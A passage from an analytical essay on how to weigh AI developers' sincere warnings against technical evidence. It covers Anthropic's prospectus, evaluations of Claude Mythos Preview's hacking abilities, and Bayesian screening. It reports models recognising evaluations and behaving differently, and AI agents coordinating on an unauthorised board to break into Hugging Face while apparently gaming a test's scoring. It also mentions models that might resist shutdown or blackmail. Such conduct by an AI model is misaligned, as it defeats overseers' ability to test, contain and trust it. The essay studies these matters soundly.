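Kantrowitz's argument about motive is stronger, since anyone planning a publicity campaign should have expected calls for regulation. But he is discussing posts by individual researchers, and their employers can use such posts for purposes the researchers never had. Coxon was criticising the companies, yet ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes both as treating his resignation as an opportunity to draw attention to their own safety work and present themselves as the cautious leaders of the market when they needed new capital.

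OpenAI's early history shows how differently people in one company can see the same proposal. In 2017, the policy adviser Page Hedley suggested a coalition of AI laboratories. In an April 2026 *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not see how averting an arms race would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

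This is one man's memory of what another said, and Brockman may remember it differently. Alexander places the incident in a longer struggle between Amodei's faction, which cared most about safety, and Brockman's, which cared most about the business and usually won. If OpenAI had publicly warned of an arms race at that time, some executives might have approved the warning because they hoped for cooperation, and others because it would interest investors. The result of a sincerity test would have depended on which executives were tested.

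### What a restricted release shows about motives

Outsiders who can't interview executives often try to infer a company's motives from what it does. When several explanations predict the same behaviour, outsiders can't tell from that behaviour which one is right. Economists and statisticians call this an identification problem.

A company that offers a new model to only a few selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, may be worried about misuse. It may also lack the computing capacity to serve everyone, or hope that exclusivity will make the model more desirable. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Commitments of that size make a shortage of capacity a plausible reason for a company to restrict a model, but they aren't evidence that it was Anthropic's reason for restricting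 Mythos.

Suppose we start out thinking that caution, scarce capacity and marketing are equally likely explanations, and that each would lead a company to restrict its model 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is then 1, so each still has a probability of one third after the company restricts the model. Commentators who began by suspecting marketing will probably feel that the restriction confirmed their view, and so will those who began by trusting the company.

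Later events may be more informative. Suppose the company opens a large data centre and still doesn't release the model widely. If the chance of this is 70% when the motive is caution, 10% when it is scarce capacity, and 40% when it is marketing, the probabilities of those motives become about 58%, 8% and 33%. Scarce capacity now looks unlikely, but marketing is as likely as before. Evidence of precautions that cost the company money and that it never mentioned in public would help separate caution from marketing, because secret precautions can't serve as advertising.

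Two motives can also each be enough to produce the same decision. Suppose the safety team and the marketing department would each have insisted on restricting the model, whatever the other thought. Taking away either motive alone would then have changed nothing, so we can't find the real reason by asking which one made the difference. It is also unclear what it would mean to call such a decision 60% caution and 40% marketing.

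Even if we knew how much each motive influenced the company, we would not know how dangerous its model is. If leaked emails proved that the company was only short of chips and never considered the danger, the model could still be very dangerous, even if no one had checked.

### Honest researchers and selective publication

Motives can also affect a company's warnings without making anyone say something they don't believe. Researchers produce findings, but other people usually decide which findings to announce, when, and how prominently. The public may get a false picture even if each announcement accurately reports what an honest researcher believes.

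In an invented example, twenty teams at a company independently test the same model for a dangerous ability. Each test detects the ability 80% of the time if the model has it, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time if it doesn't. The company announces that one of its teams has found the ability, and doesn't mention the others.

If twenty teams test a model for an ability, at least one is almost certain to detect it if the model has it, and there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the model lacks it. For a company that announces any positive result, the likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 0.64, or about 1.6, which should raise a prior of 20% to only about 28%. A reader who assumes that only one team ran the test will instead divide the 80% detection rate by the 5% false-alarm rate, get a likelihood ratio of 16, and raise the same prior to 80%. If she also learned that the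 other nineteen teams had found nothing, she should conclude that the model almost certainly lacks the ability.

Everyone in this example could pass a sincerity test. The team with the positive result believes it, and the press officer has reported it correctly. But somebody decided to leave out the number of tests, perhaps because nineteen failures seemed uninteresting.

A company that preferred to seem safe could use the same method. If the model does have the ability, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the twenty teams will miss it, so the company would almost always have an honest negative result to publish.

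Companies also choose which dangers to discuss. Bender and Whittaker listed neglected present harms, and in an interview with the Associated Press, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, added military systems that already use AI to kill people. The executives who talk about extinction may believe what they say, but someone who heard only from them would have a poor idea of the full range of risks.

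Companies sometimes publish a fact in one place and omit it from another where readers would look for it. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* summarises Reuters' review of a draft of Anthropic's share prospectus. In the draft, Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive" but gave no figure for its spending. It had said separately that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during one sample week in July. That figure is only a partial account of its spending, but an investor who read only the draft would not have seen it.

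### *Omnicare* and Anthropic's prospectus

American courts have had to decide whether an honest opinion can mislead people through what it omits. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing homes, told investors in a public share offering that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from those manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued, though they expressly declined to accuse Omnicare of fraud.

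Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, explained that an honest opinion does not become a false statement of fact when it turns out to be wrong. A chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market makes a false statement if a competitor already sells a sharper one. But if she says only that she believes this, and she does, her statement is true because it describes her belief.

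Omnicare argued that sincerity should also protect it against complaints about omissions. According to ABA Journal's *Misleading corporate statements of opinion can be basis for investor suits*, Kagan saw "more than a kernel of truth" in this argument but rejected it. A reasonable investor may take an opinion to imply something about how the company looked into the matter or what it knew. If the company leaves out facts that conflict with that implication, even a sincere opinion can mislead.

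The U.S. Supreme Court did not require companies to mention every fact that counts against their opinions. Investors who sue must also identify particular missing facts about the basis for the opinion, which JD Supra notes the Court called "no small task". The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone. But it recognised that people rely on a company's opinion partly because they assume the company has looked into the matter. A sincerity test does not examine this step from evidence to belief.

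Anthropic made its registration statement public on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risk factors take up 93 of the document's 335 pages. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the founders also wrote, in a letter to prospective shareholders, that they had started the company largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. The document is therefore a warning, a statement of purpose and an offer to sell shares.

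The number of pages is poor evidence of how worried Anthropic is. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, and adding a paragraph is easy, so lawyers have good reason to include dangers that the executives consider remote. Legal caution can't be the whole explanation, because few companies, if any, have told investors that their product could lead to human extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already raised the question in September of how the companies' lawyers would word such a risk. The lawyers' final wording may not match the beliefs of any one executive.

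Readers of the filing have also disagreed about its tone. thezvi thinks Anthropic played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He adds that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. Hubinger fears a superintelligence that arises this way. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety".

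Under *Omnicare*, a broad warning that AI could be catastrophic is unlikely to cause Anthropic much trouble with investors, but reassuring opinions carry more risk. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release, and may be wrong. Suppose it had written that it believed its released models were safe, but left out that models can sometimes tell when researchers are testing them and may behave differently. Its executives might have believed the statement, but investors would have assumed the tests were better evidence than they were.

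In the draft that Reuters reviewed, Anthropic disclosed that models' possible awareness of its evaluations "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This disclosure is more useful to an outsider than another assurance that the company is worried, because it describes a weakness in the evidence.

A company could also break the rule by exaggerating a danger. Suppose it told investors that it believed its model could break into most hospital networks, but didn't mention that the only successful test had used networks with hardly any defences. An investor who paid more for its shares because the model sounded powerful, as Serazio suggests investors do, might have a legal claim even if the executives were sincere.

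The provision at issue in *Omnicare* applies to registration statements, not to Amodei's essays or his employees' posts on X. It also covers only omissions that would matter to a reasonable investor, whose interests differ from the public's. thezvi jokes that if Anthropic's technology kills everyone, its shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore the probability of extinction, so the company has little commercial reason to estimate it carefully in a prospectus.

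## Testing the danger claim itself

An investor may be able to ignore what a model could do to a hospital's computers, but the hospital can't. It needs someone to examine the danger itself, by trying the model out, studying real incidents or calculating what could happen. A careful evaluator takes six steps:

1. State the claim so that it could fail. No result could refute "this model is dangerous", but a test could refute "this model can take over a company's network while security staff defend it".
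2. Split the claim into parts, because a model that finds flaws in software may still be unable to use them.
3. Choose a test for each part whose result would probably be different if that part were false.
4. Fix the comparison before looking at the results. What matters is usually how much the model adds to what people could already do without it.
5. Check the elicitation, which is the effort that testers put into getting a model to show everything it can do.
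6. Report what the test cannot reach.

Claude Mythos Preview is a good example because outsiders have now examined much of what Anthropic said about it in April 2026. Altman called the warning marketing. Yann LeCun called the affair "BS from self-delusion", which implies that Anthropic was sincere but wrong, so only tests of the model can show whether he is right.

The claim has four parts: Mythos finds serious software flaws, it turns them into working attacks, it can take over defended networks, and only a model of its kind can do these things. Anthropic's engineers asserted the first two outright, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build complete attacks worried them most. Many people took the announcement to imply the other two, and a hospital would badly want to know whether they are true.

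### Finding serious flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Mythos to search for security flaws. Anthropic put a program's source code on a computer with no internet connection and gave Mythos a prompt that amounted to "please find a security vulnerability". Each copy of the model focused on a different file, ran the program to check its guesses, and wrote a report if it found something. Most of the flaws described in the paper let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Standard tools detect such errors automatically, so an imaginary flaw is hard to mistake for a real one.

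Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. Anthropic said there were thousands of other serious flaws, but it kept most of the details secret because the programmers who maintain the software had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the candidate flaws.

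Anthropic did publish cryptographic hashes of some reports. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Nobody can work out the file from its hash, but anyone who later receives the file can check that the two match, so Anthropic can't write the report after publishing its hash. But until the file is released, it could be empty, as Carlini and colleagues admit. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier still complained that the company was asking people to trust it, and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

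Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% of them real, but only 62.4% high or critical. In November, Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that the firms had confirmed 6,009 of 6,376 findings, or 94%. That count includes flaws found by other Claude models, flaws that someone had already reported, and flaws that maintainers don't think worth repairing.

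Anthropic engaged those firms, so the maintainers' responses are more independent evidence. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports sent to them and repaired 629 flaws. The low number of repairs is only weak evidence that the other reported flaws aren't real, because many maintainers are volunteers with more reports than they can handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

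Maintainers did often disagree with Claude about severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Part of this gap is probably statistical, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look worst, and items chosen for their high scores usually get lower scores on average when someone else rates them.

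The gap also shows that early samples can mislead. In April, reviewers had agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and Carlini and colleagues said that if this rate held, they would have over a thousand more critical flaws. Agreement was clearly lower in the larger May sample.

Mythos's improvement over earlier models at finding flaws is harder to measure. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, compared with 22 that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. But PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* explains that Mozilla had also become better at using such models. The twelvefold increase therefore reflects both improvements.

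The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI scanners. Mythos produced five findings, one of which was a real but minor security flaw. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos found problems better than earlier tools did.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose after Mythos launched, to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may not be due to Mythos alone, because Anthropic's free credits were also helping to pay for the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos does seem to raise fewer false alarms, which matters when people have to check every report.

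Mythos finds many serious flaws, and people outside Anthropic have confirmed many of them. The evidence doesn't show that it was far better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Mythos also overrates the severity of the flaws it finds.

### Turning flaws into attacks

To take advantage of a flaw, someone must write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. Anthropic had a much better comparison for exploits, because it gave Mythos the same set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that it had earlier given Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181.

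Carlini and colleagues explain in a footnote that the 181 exploits worked against a test program that imitated part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code. To take over somebody's computer through the real browser, an attacker would need at least one more flaw to get through the sandbox. The comparison between the two models is still fair, because both faced the same target.

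Other results involved complete systems. Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and, with no human help after the initial request, wrote an exploit that gives an attacker full control of a server over the internet. The flaw is now public, so outsiders can examine it. An independent company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

Anthropic also reported failures. After several thousand scans, Mythos could not remotely exploit any of the flaws it had found in the Linux kernel, though it did write exploits for attackers who already had an ordinary account on the machine. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate, but couldn't produce a working attack. A company determined to frighten people would have had little reason to include these failures, which help show the limits of the model's ability.

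Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits. Mythos scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic supported the development of two of the most informative benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so these results are not wholly independent of the company. But they agree with tests in which Anthropic had no such role, and even the low end of the interval is ahead of the trend. This part of the claim is true, and it is where Mythos improved most on earlier models.

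### Taking over defended networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has run hacking tests on AI models since 2023. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that AISI's task was to measure what Mythos could do, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. It failed on a second simulation, an industrial system called Cooling Tower.

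AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the checkpoint's results from May, along with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Took over The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Never |
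| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes would still appear about 37% of the time. Completing Cooling Tower for the first time is better evidence that the newer version was stronger. But one success is enough to show that a model can do a task, and Mythos had several.

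However, no defenders were watching these networks for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI had also told it to attack and placed it inside the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

The missing alerts matter because they let an attacker keep trying. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and can try ten times has a 97% chance of getting in at least once. If the first clumsy attempt alerts the security team, the attacker may not get another. We can't tell from the results how much of Mythos's success depended on being able to act conspicuously without being stopped.

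AISI's test therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim about defended networks. AISI acknowledged that its target was easy and has said it will build simulations with active defences.

### Whether only such a model can do it

AISLE, a startup that runs its own AI system for finding software flaws, tested small, cheap models on Anthropic's most prominent examples. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Many sceptics took this to mean that Mythos was nothing special.

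The small models had a lot of help. AISLE gave them the one function that contained the flaw, and told them that the function handled data arriving over the network and that the sender controlled the length of that data. Mythos had scanned hundreds of files to reach that function. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the models also needed a description of the flaw and hints. Fort acknowledged that his experiments did not show small models finding and exploiting the flaw from beginning to end. Only one of the eight models recovered the full reasoning for the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

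A reader then suggested testing the models on the FreeBSD function after its maintainers had repaired it, much as a hearing experiment includes trials with only noise. AISLE ran six models three times each on both versions. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the broken code and in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

Taken together, the six models have a hit rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 67%, so a report from them has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as for the sincere but easily alarmed developer in the earlier invented example. If one function in a thousand contained such a flaw, only about one in 670 of their reports would be right. The models differed widely, though, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120b, made no mistakes in its six runs. Fort also thinks the prompt may have pushed the models towards finding something.

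AISLE has since partly answered the objection about help. Its *System Over Model* describes a program that uses small models to scan whole codebases without telling them where to look. The program repeatedly detected the same FreeBSD flaw and found new FreeBSD bugs that maintainers confirmed. According to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), AISLE had also found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. AISLE has a commercial interest in showing that a good system matters more than an expensive model, but the maintainers who accepted its reports do not share that interest.

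Finding flaws, then, does not require a model like Mythos. Anthropic had not really said otherwise, since Carlini and colleagues described Opus 4.6 as extremely competent at the task and advised defenders to start using models already on sale. In April, it was much closer to the truth to say that building exploits required a model like Mythos. Fort himself thinks Mythos stands apart there. The FreeBSD attack was too long to fit in one message, and none of the small models came up with the solution Mythos used, which was to split it across several. But by May, GPT-5.5 had equalled the first version of Mythos on The Last Ones.

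LeCun's charge of self-delusion fails when applied to the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. A delusion among Anthropic's staff could not have led Mozilla to repair 271 flaws or enabled the model to get through AISI's simulation. He has a better case on severity, where Anthropic relied too heavily on its model's own ratings, and against anyone who thought the tests had shown what Mythos could do against a defended network.

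### A trial with people in a laboratory

A tester can run a model on hacking tasks thousands of times and have a computer check the results. In biology, the fear is that a model might help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Testing this is slower because it requires people to work in laboratories for several weeks, using harmless substitutes. The test aims to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already have.

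Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 participants with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

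A headline reporting that the models made no significant difference would be accurate, but too few people finished to conclude that the models had no effect. If the models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it about three times in four.

The individual tasks provide more information, since many more people completed at least one. The group with models did better on four of the five. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given their data and assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies in that range, which runs from models making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed to making them more than two and a half times as likely.

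The interval is wider for a project with several steps. Suppose a plan requires three independent steps that novices rarely manage, and models multiply the chance of completing each step by the same factor. A factor of 1.4 would make the whole plan 2.7 times as likely to succeed, and the ends of the interval would make it 0.4 times or 18 times as likely. The trial counts against the claim that mid-2025 models let most novices do this work, since about 95% of those who had the models still failed, but it can't distinguish a harmless model from one that makes a rare success several times more common.

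The trial by Hong and colleagues is also weak evidence about newer models, because its participants used models from mid-2025. A later model might give better advice about a failed experiment or interpret a photograph of a contaminated dish. People may also have become better at asking models for help. The trial therefore can't establish whether Anthropic's strict filters on biological questions are wise or excessive for its 2026 models.

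### Calculating a danger that nobody can try out

Nobody can test for a worldwide catastrophe by causing one. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced this problem in 1942, when Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and burn the whole atmosphere.

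His colleagues worked on the question before they exploded the first bomb in July 1945, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave a fuller analysis in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). The fire could sustain itself only if the burning air gained more energy from fusion than it lost as radiation, so they compared the two. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than it probably does. Even so, the losses were always larger. At the worst temperature they considered, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, and the bombs of the time could not heat a large enough volume of air to that temperature.

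This calculation tests the claim about as directly as possible without risking the atmosphere. It specifies a mechanism and a condition under which it would work, using quantities that other physicists can measure. Teller raised the alarm and then helped to show that it was false, but the calculation does not depend on his sincerity.

Calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release as much energy as about 6 million tons of TNT. It released as much as 15 million tons would, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Konopinski and his colleagues knew that their argument was complicated and had little experimental support, and they recommended more work. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) argues that if a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one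 in a billion, most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a mistake in the calculation.

### Amodei's botnet warning

Amodei's September 2026 warning about a botnet can be tested in some of the same ways. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Criminals have built them for decades, so the warning can be compared with records of past ones. Antonakakis and colleagues traced one of these in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017). Mirai controlled 600,000 devices at its peak, mostly devices such as cameras and routers, which it hijacked with the help of a short list of common passwords.

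If a botnet spreads from machine to machine, whether it grows depends on a number much like the ratio of gains to losses in burning air:

$$R = \text{new machines hijacked per day by each machine} \times \text{days until someone cleans it}$$

If each hijacked machine takes over 0.3 others a day and its owner cleans it after two days, R is 0.6 and the botnet dies out. If cleaning takes five days, R is 1.5 and it grows. Evaluators can estimate parts of this by measuring how often a model breaks into typical machines, scanning the internet to count machines with a known flaw, and looking up how quickly owners install security updates. They can also check how much memory a model needs. Home cameras could not run a frontier model, so the model would have to direct them from larger computers, which are fewer and usually better guarded.

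The estimate would be much less reliable than the one for the atmosphere. Nitrogen always behaves the same way, but defenders react, and they might disconnect whole networks once an attack became obvious. An attacker can also look for new flaws when owners repair the old ones. A calculation could therefore show that a particular model could overwhelm today's defences, or that it probably couldn't, but the answer might change within months. The calculation also wouldn't show how much harm the botnet would do, or whether an AI would build one without a person telling it to.

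### What the Hugging Face attack shows

Real incidents can provide some evidence about that last question. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

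METR's report is strong evidence that agents can coordinate in large numbers and attack a real company that nobody told them to attack. AISI's simulations could not have shown this, because AISI told the model to attack an artificial target. The report also makes the claim about defended networks somewhat more plausible for models of this generation, although Hugging Face is only one company and the agents belonged to OpenAI.

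However, METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. That doesn't suggest that they wanted power or meant to harm anyone, though their motive might matter little to a victim. They were also taking part in a hacking test, so hacking was already part of their task. To estimate how often agents do this, investigators would need more than one incident. They would need to know how many similar tests ended without a break-in and how many break-ins nobody noticed.

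### Estimates of extinction

An estimate of extinction risk has a few parts that people can test. Suppose someone arrives at Hubinger's 10% by assuming a 50% chance that developers build a superintelligence within the decade, a 40% chance that people lose control of it if they do, and a 50% chance that it then kills everyone. These numbers are invented, but any such estimate needs similar steps.

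Scored forecasts of AI progress, like those from the forecasting tournament, provide evidence about the first step. For the second, researchers can study whether current models resist correction, and the Hugging Face attack shows that developers sometimes lose control of current agents for a while. Researchers can measure almost nothing about the last step. If better evidence raised the chance of superintelligence from 50% to 90%, the overall probability would rise to 18%, but it would still depend on two numbers that were more or less guesses.

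Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody can check odds like these. She is right about the figure itself. Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident at a nuclear power station from records of how often pumps and valves fail. There are no such records for estimating the chance that a superintelligence would kill its makers. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no record of burning atmospheres either, but they had equations for how nitrogen behaves. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do.

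Her objection applies equally to very low estimates. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is no easier to check than Hubinger's 10%, so a critic who rejects one number as unscientific can't use the other as a finding. The objection doesn't imply that the danger is absent, or that all arguments about it are equally good. People can't treat the percentage as a measurement, but they can still examine the reasons behind an estimate and test the parts that can be tested.

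### How evaluations go wrong

Flaws in elicitation usually make a test understate what a model can do. A model can't complete a 32-step attack by luck, but it may fail because the tester gave it poor tools or too little time. For its trend estimates, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare new models with old ones, and says this understates their abilities. It allowed 100 million tokens on the simulated networks, and expected Mythos to do even better with more.

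A failure to find a dangerous ability is therefore only as informative as the effort behind it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability. If a weak test would reveal it half the time, a negative result lowers that probability to 33%. A negative result from a thorough test that would reveal it 95% of the time lowers the probability to about 5%. A developer could get reassurance by not trying very hard, whether because it wanted that result or because it was short of time. More effort doesn't solve every problem, since models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, as Anthropic told its investors.

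Evaluators also need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Anthropic let AISI examine Mythos. But according to the Bloomberg columnist, Anthropic refused to let a British agency test its latest model. If developers allow tests mainly when they expect to like the results, the published evaluations will give a misleading picture even if each one is sound.

Evaluators may not receive the same version of a model that customers use. Epoch AI explains that some early tests used a weaker version of Mythos than the one Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners, and that this led people to conclude that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5. They had read the results correctly, but the tests had not measured the partners' version.

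Even a good result soon goes out of date. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, so a reassuring test from last year may be weak evidence about this year's models.

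Alarming results also go out of date. Mozilla had fixed all the flaws behind Mythos's 181 Firefox exploits by version 148, so those exploits no longer work on updated browsers.

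## How much weight sincerity evidence deserves beside technical evidence

Suppose a hospital's security officer has read AISI's results on Mythos and then hears that Anthropic's staff are sincerely frightened of the model. Their fear gives her no further reason to worry if it comes from those same results. It might give her one if it comes from something she hasn't seen, depending on how well the staff judge dangers of this kind.

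### Counting the same evidence twice

A fact screens off a piece of evidence when anyone who knows the fact has nothing more to learn from the evidence. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who knows nothing else will reasonably believe the geologist and doubt the boy. But if both present full and equally good technical cases, the references check out, and the listener can follow the arguments, the geologist has at most a slight advantage. Credentials don't screen off arguments in return. Someone who has heard a good argument from one physicist and a bad one from another shouldn't treat their claims as equally likely just because both are physicists.

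The reason is that true claims tend to leave evidence, and experts form their beliefs by looking at it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign of the truth only because it is a sign of the evidence. For a listener who has the evidence and understands it,

$$P(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{evidence, expert's belief}) = P(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{evidence})$$

A sincerity test shows only that the expert has the belief, so for this listener it adds nothing either.

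In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (2009), the philosopher Brian Weatherson defines screening so that evidence screens off a belief only if the absence of the belief would also make no difference, a condition people often forget. A reader who has fully understood AISI's results should therefore be as unmoved by a researcher who shrugs at them as by one who is terrified.

Counting both a test result and the developer's belief in it uses the same evidence twice, which can lead to large errors. In an invented example, a developer runs 1,000 tests for dangerous abilities, and the ability is present in 200. The test detects a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, so it gives 160 true positives and 80 false ones. The developer believes every positive result and announces it. All 240 warnings are sincere, and a third are false. A reader who sees a positive result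 should put the chance of danger at 67%. If she then treats the developer's alarm as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, she will reach 95% and expect only about 13 of the 240 warnings to be false.

Weatherson argues that a person's judgement of the evidence does not replace that evidence, though several recent theories in philosophy seem to require that it does. He is discussing how a person should treat her own judgement, but the same question arises for people who hear experts disagree. If Hinton's and LeCun's opinions about AI replaced all the evidence behind them, the two opinions might cancel out and leave a reader with no basis for choosing between them. Weatherson answers a similar case by saying that the evidence is still there and can break the tie.

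He also imagines nine experts agreeing on a claim, and then a tenth person, who is wrong more often than right, agreeing with them. The tenth opinion counts slightly against the claim, but believing the nine is still reasonable. Likewise, someone who thinks Anthropic exaggerates shouldn't start doubting a flaw that the software's maintainers have confirmed just because Anthropic also announced it.

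An expert's judgement can still be useful after the evidence is public. Yudkowsky accepts that a good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence, and may judge a step in an argument with intuitions that took thirty years to develop. An early commenter on his post added that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. But these are reasons to value the expert's competence or unshared evidence. Sincerity is useful here only because an insincere expert's opinion wouldn't reflect either.

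### Combining a test with a warning

When a warning rests on evidence separate from the test, the two likelihood ratios can be multiplied. The table shows the resulting probability that a danger claim is true, starting from a prior of 20%. All the inputs are illustrative. The thorough test is the one just described. In the weak test, poor elicitation cuts the detection rate to 40%, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The warnings come from the two developers in the earlier example, both proven sincere. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 for the easily alarmed developer's warning and 9 for the discriminating developer's.

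| Test result | No warning | Sincere warning, easily alarmed developer | Sincere warning, discriminating developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | 27% | 69% |
| Thorough test, positive | 67% | 75% | 95% |
| Thorough test, negative | 5% | 8% | 33% |
| Weak test, positive | 67% | 75% | 95% |
| Weak test, negative | 14% | 19% | 59% |

A positive result on the thorough test, for example, multiplies the prior odds of 1/4 by 8, which gives odds of 2, or a probability of 67%. The easily alarmed developer's warning then multiplies the odds by 1.5, raising them from 2 to 3, or a probability of 75%.

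A sincere warning from the easily alarmed developer never adds more than about 8 percentage points to the probability of danger. But the discriminating developer's warning is slightly stronger evidence than a positive result from the thorough test, so technical evidence does not always outweigh a warning. If that developer is still worried after a thorough test finds nothing, the danger is more likely than it seemed at the start, and testers should find out what the developer saw that they missed.

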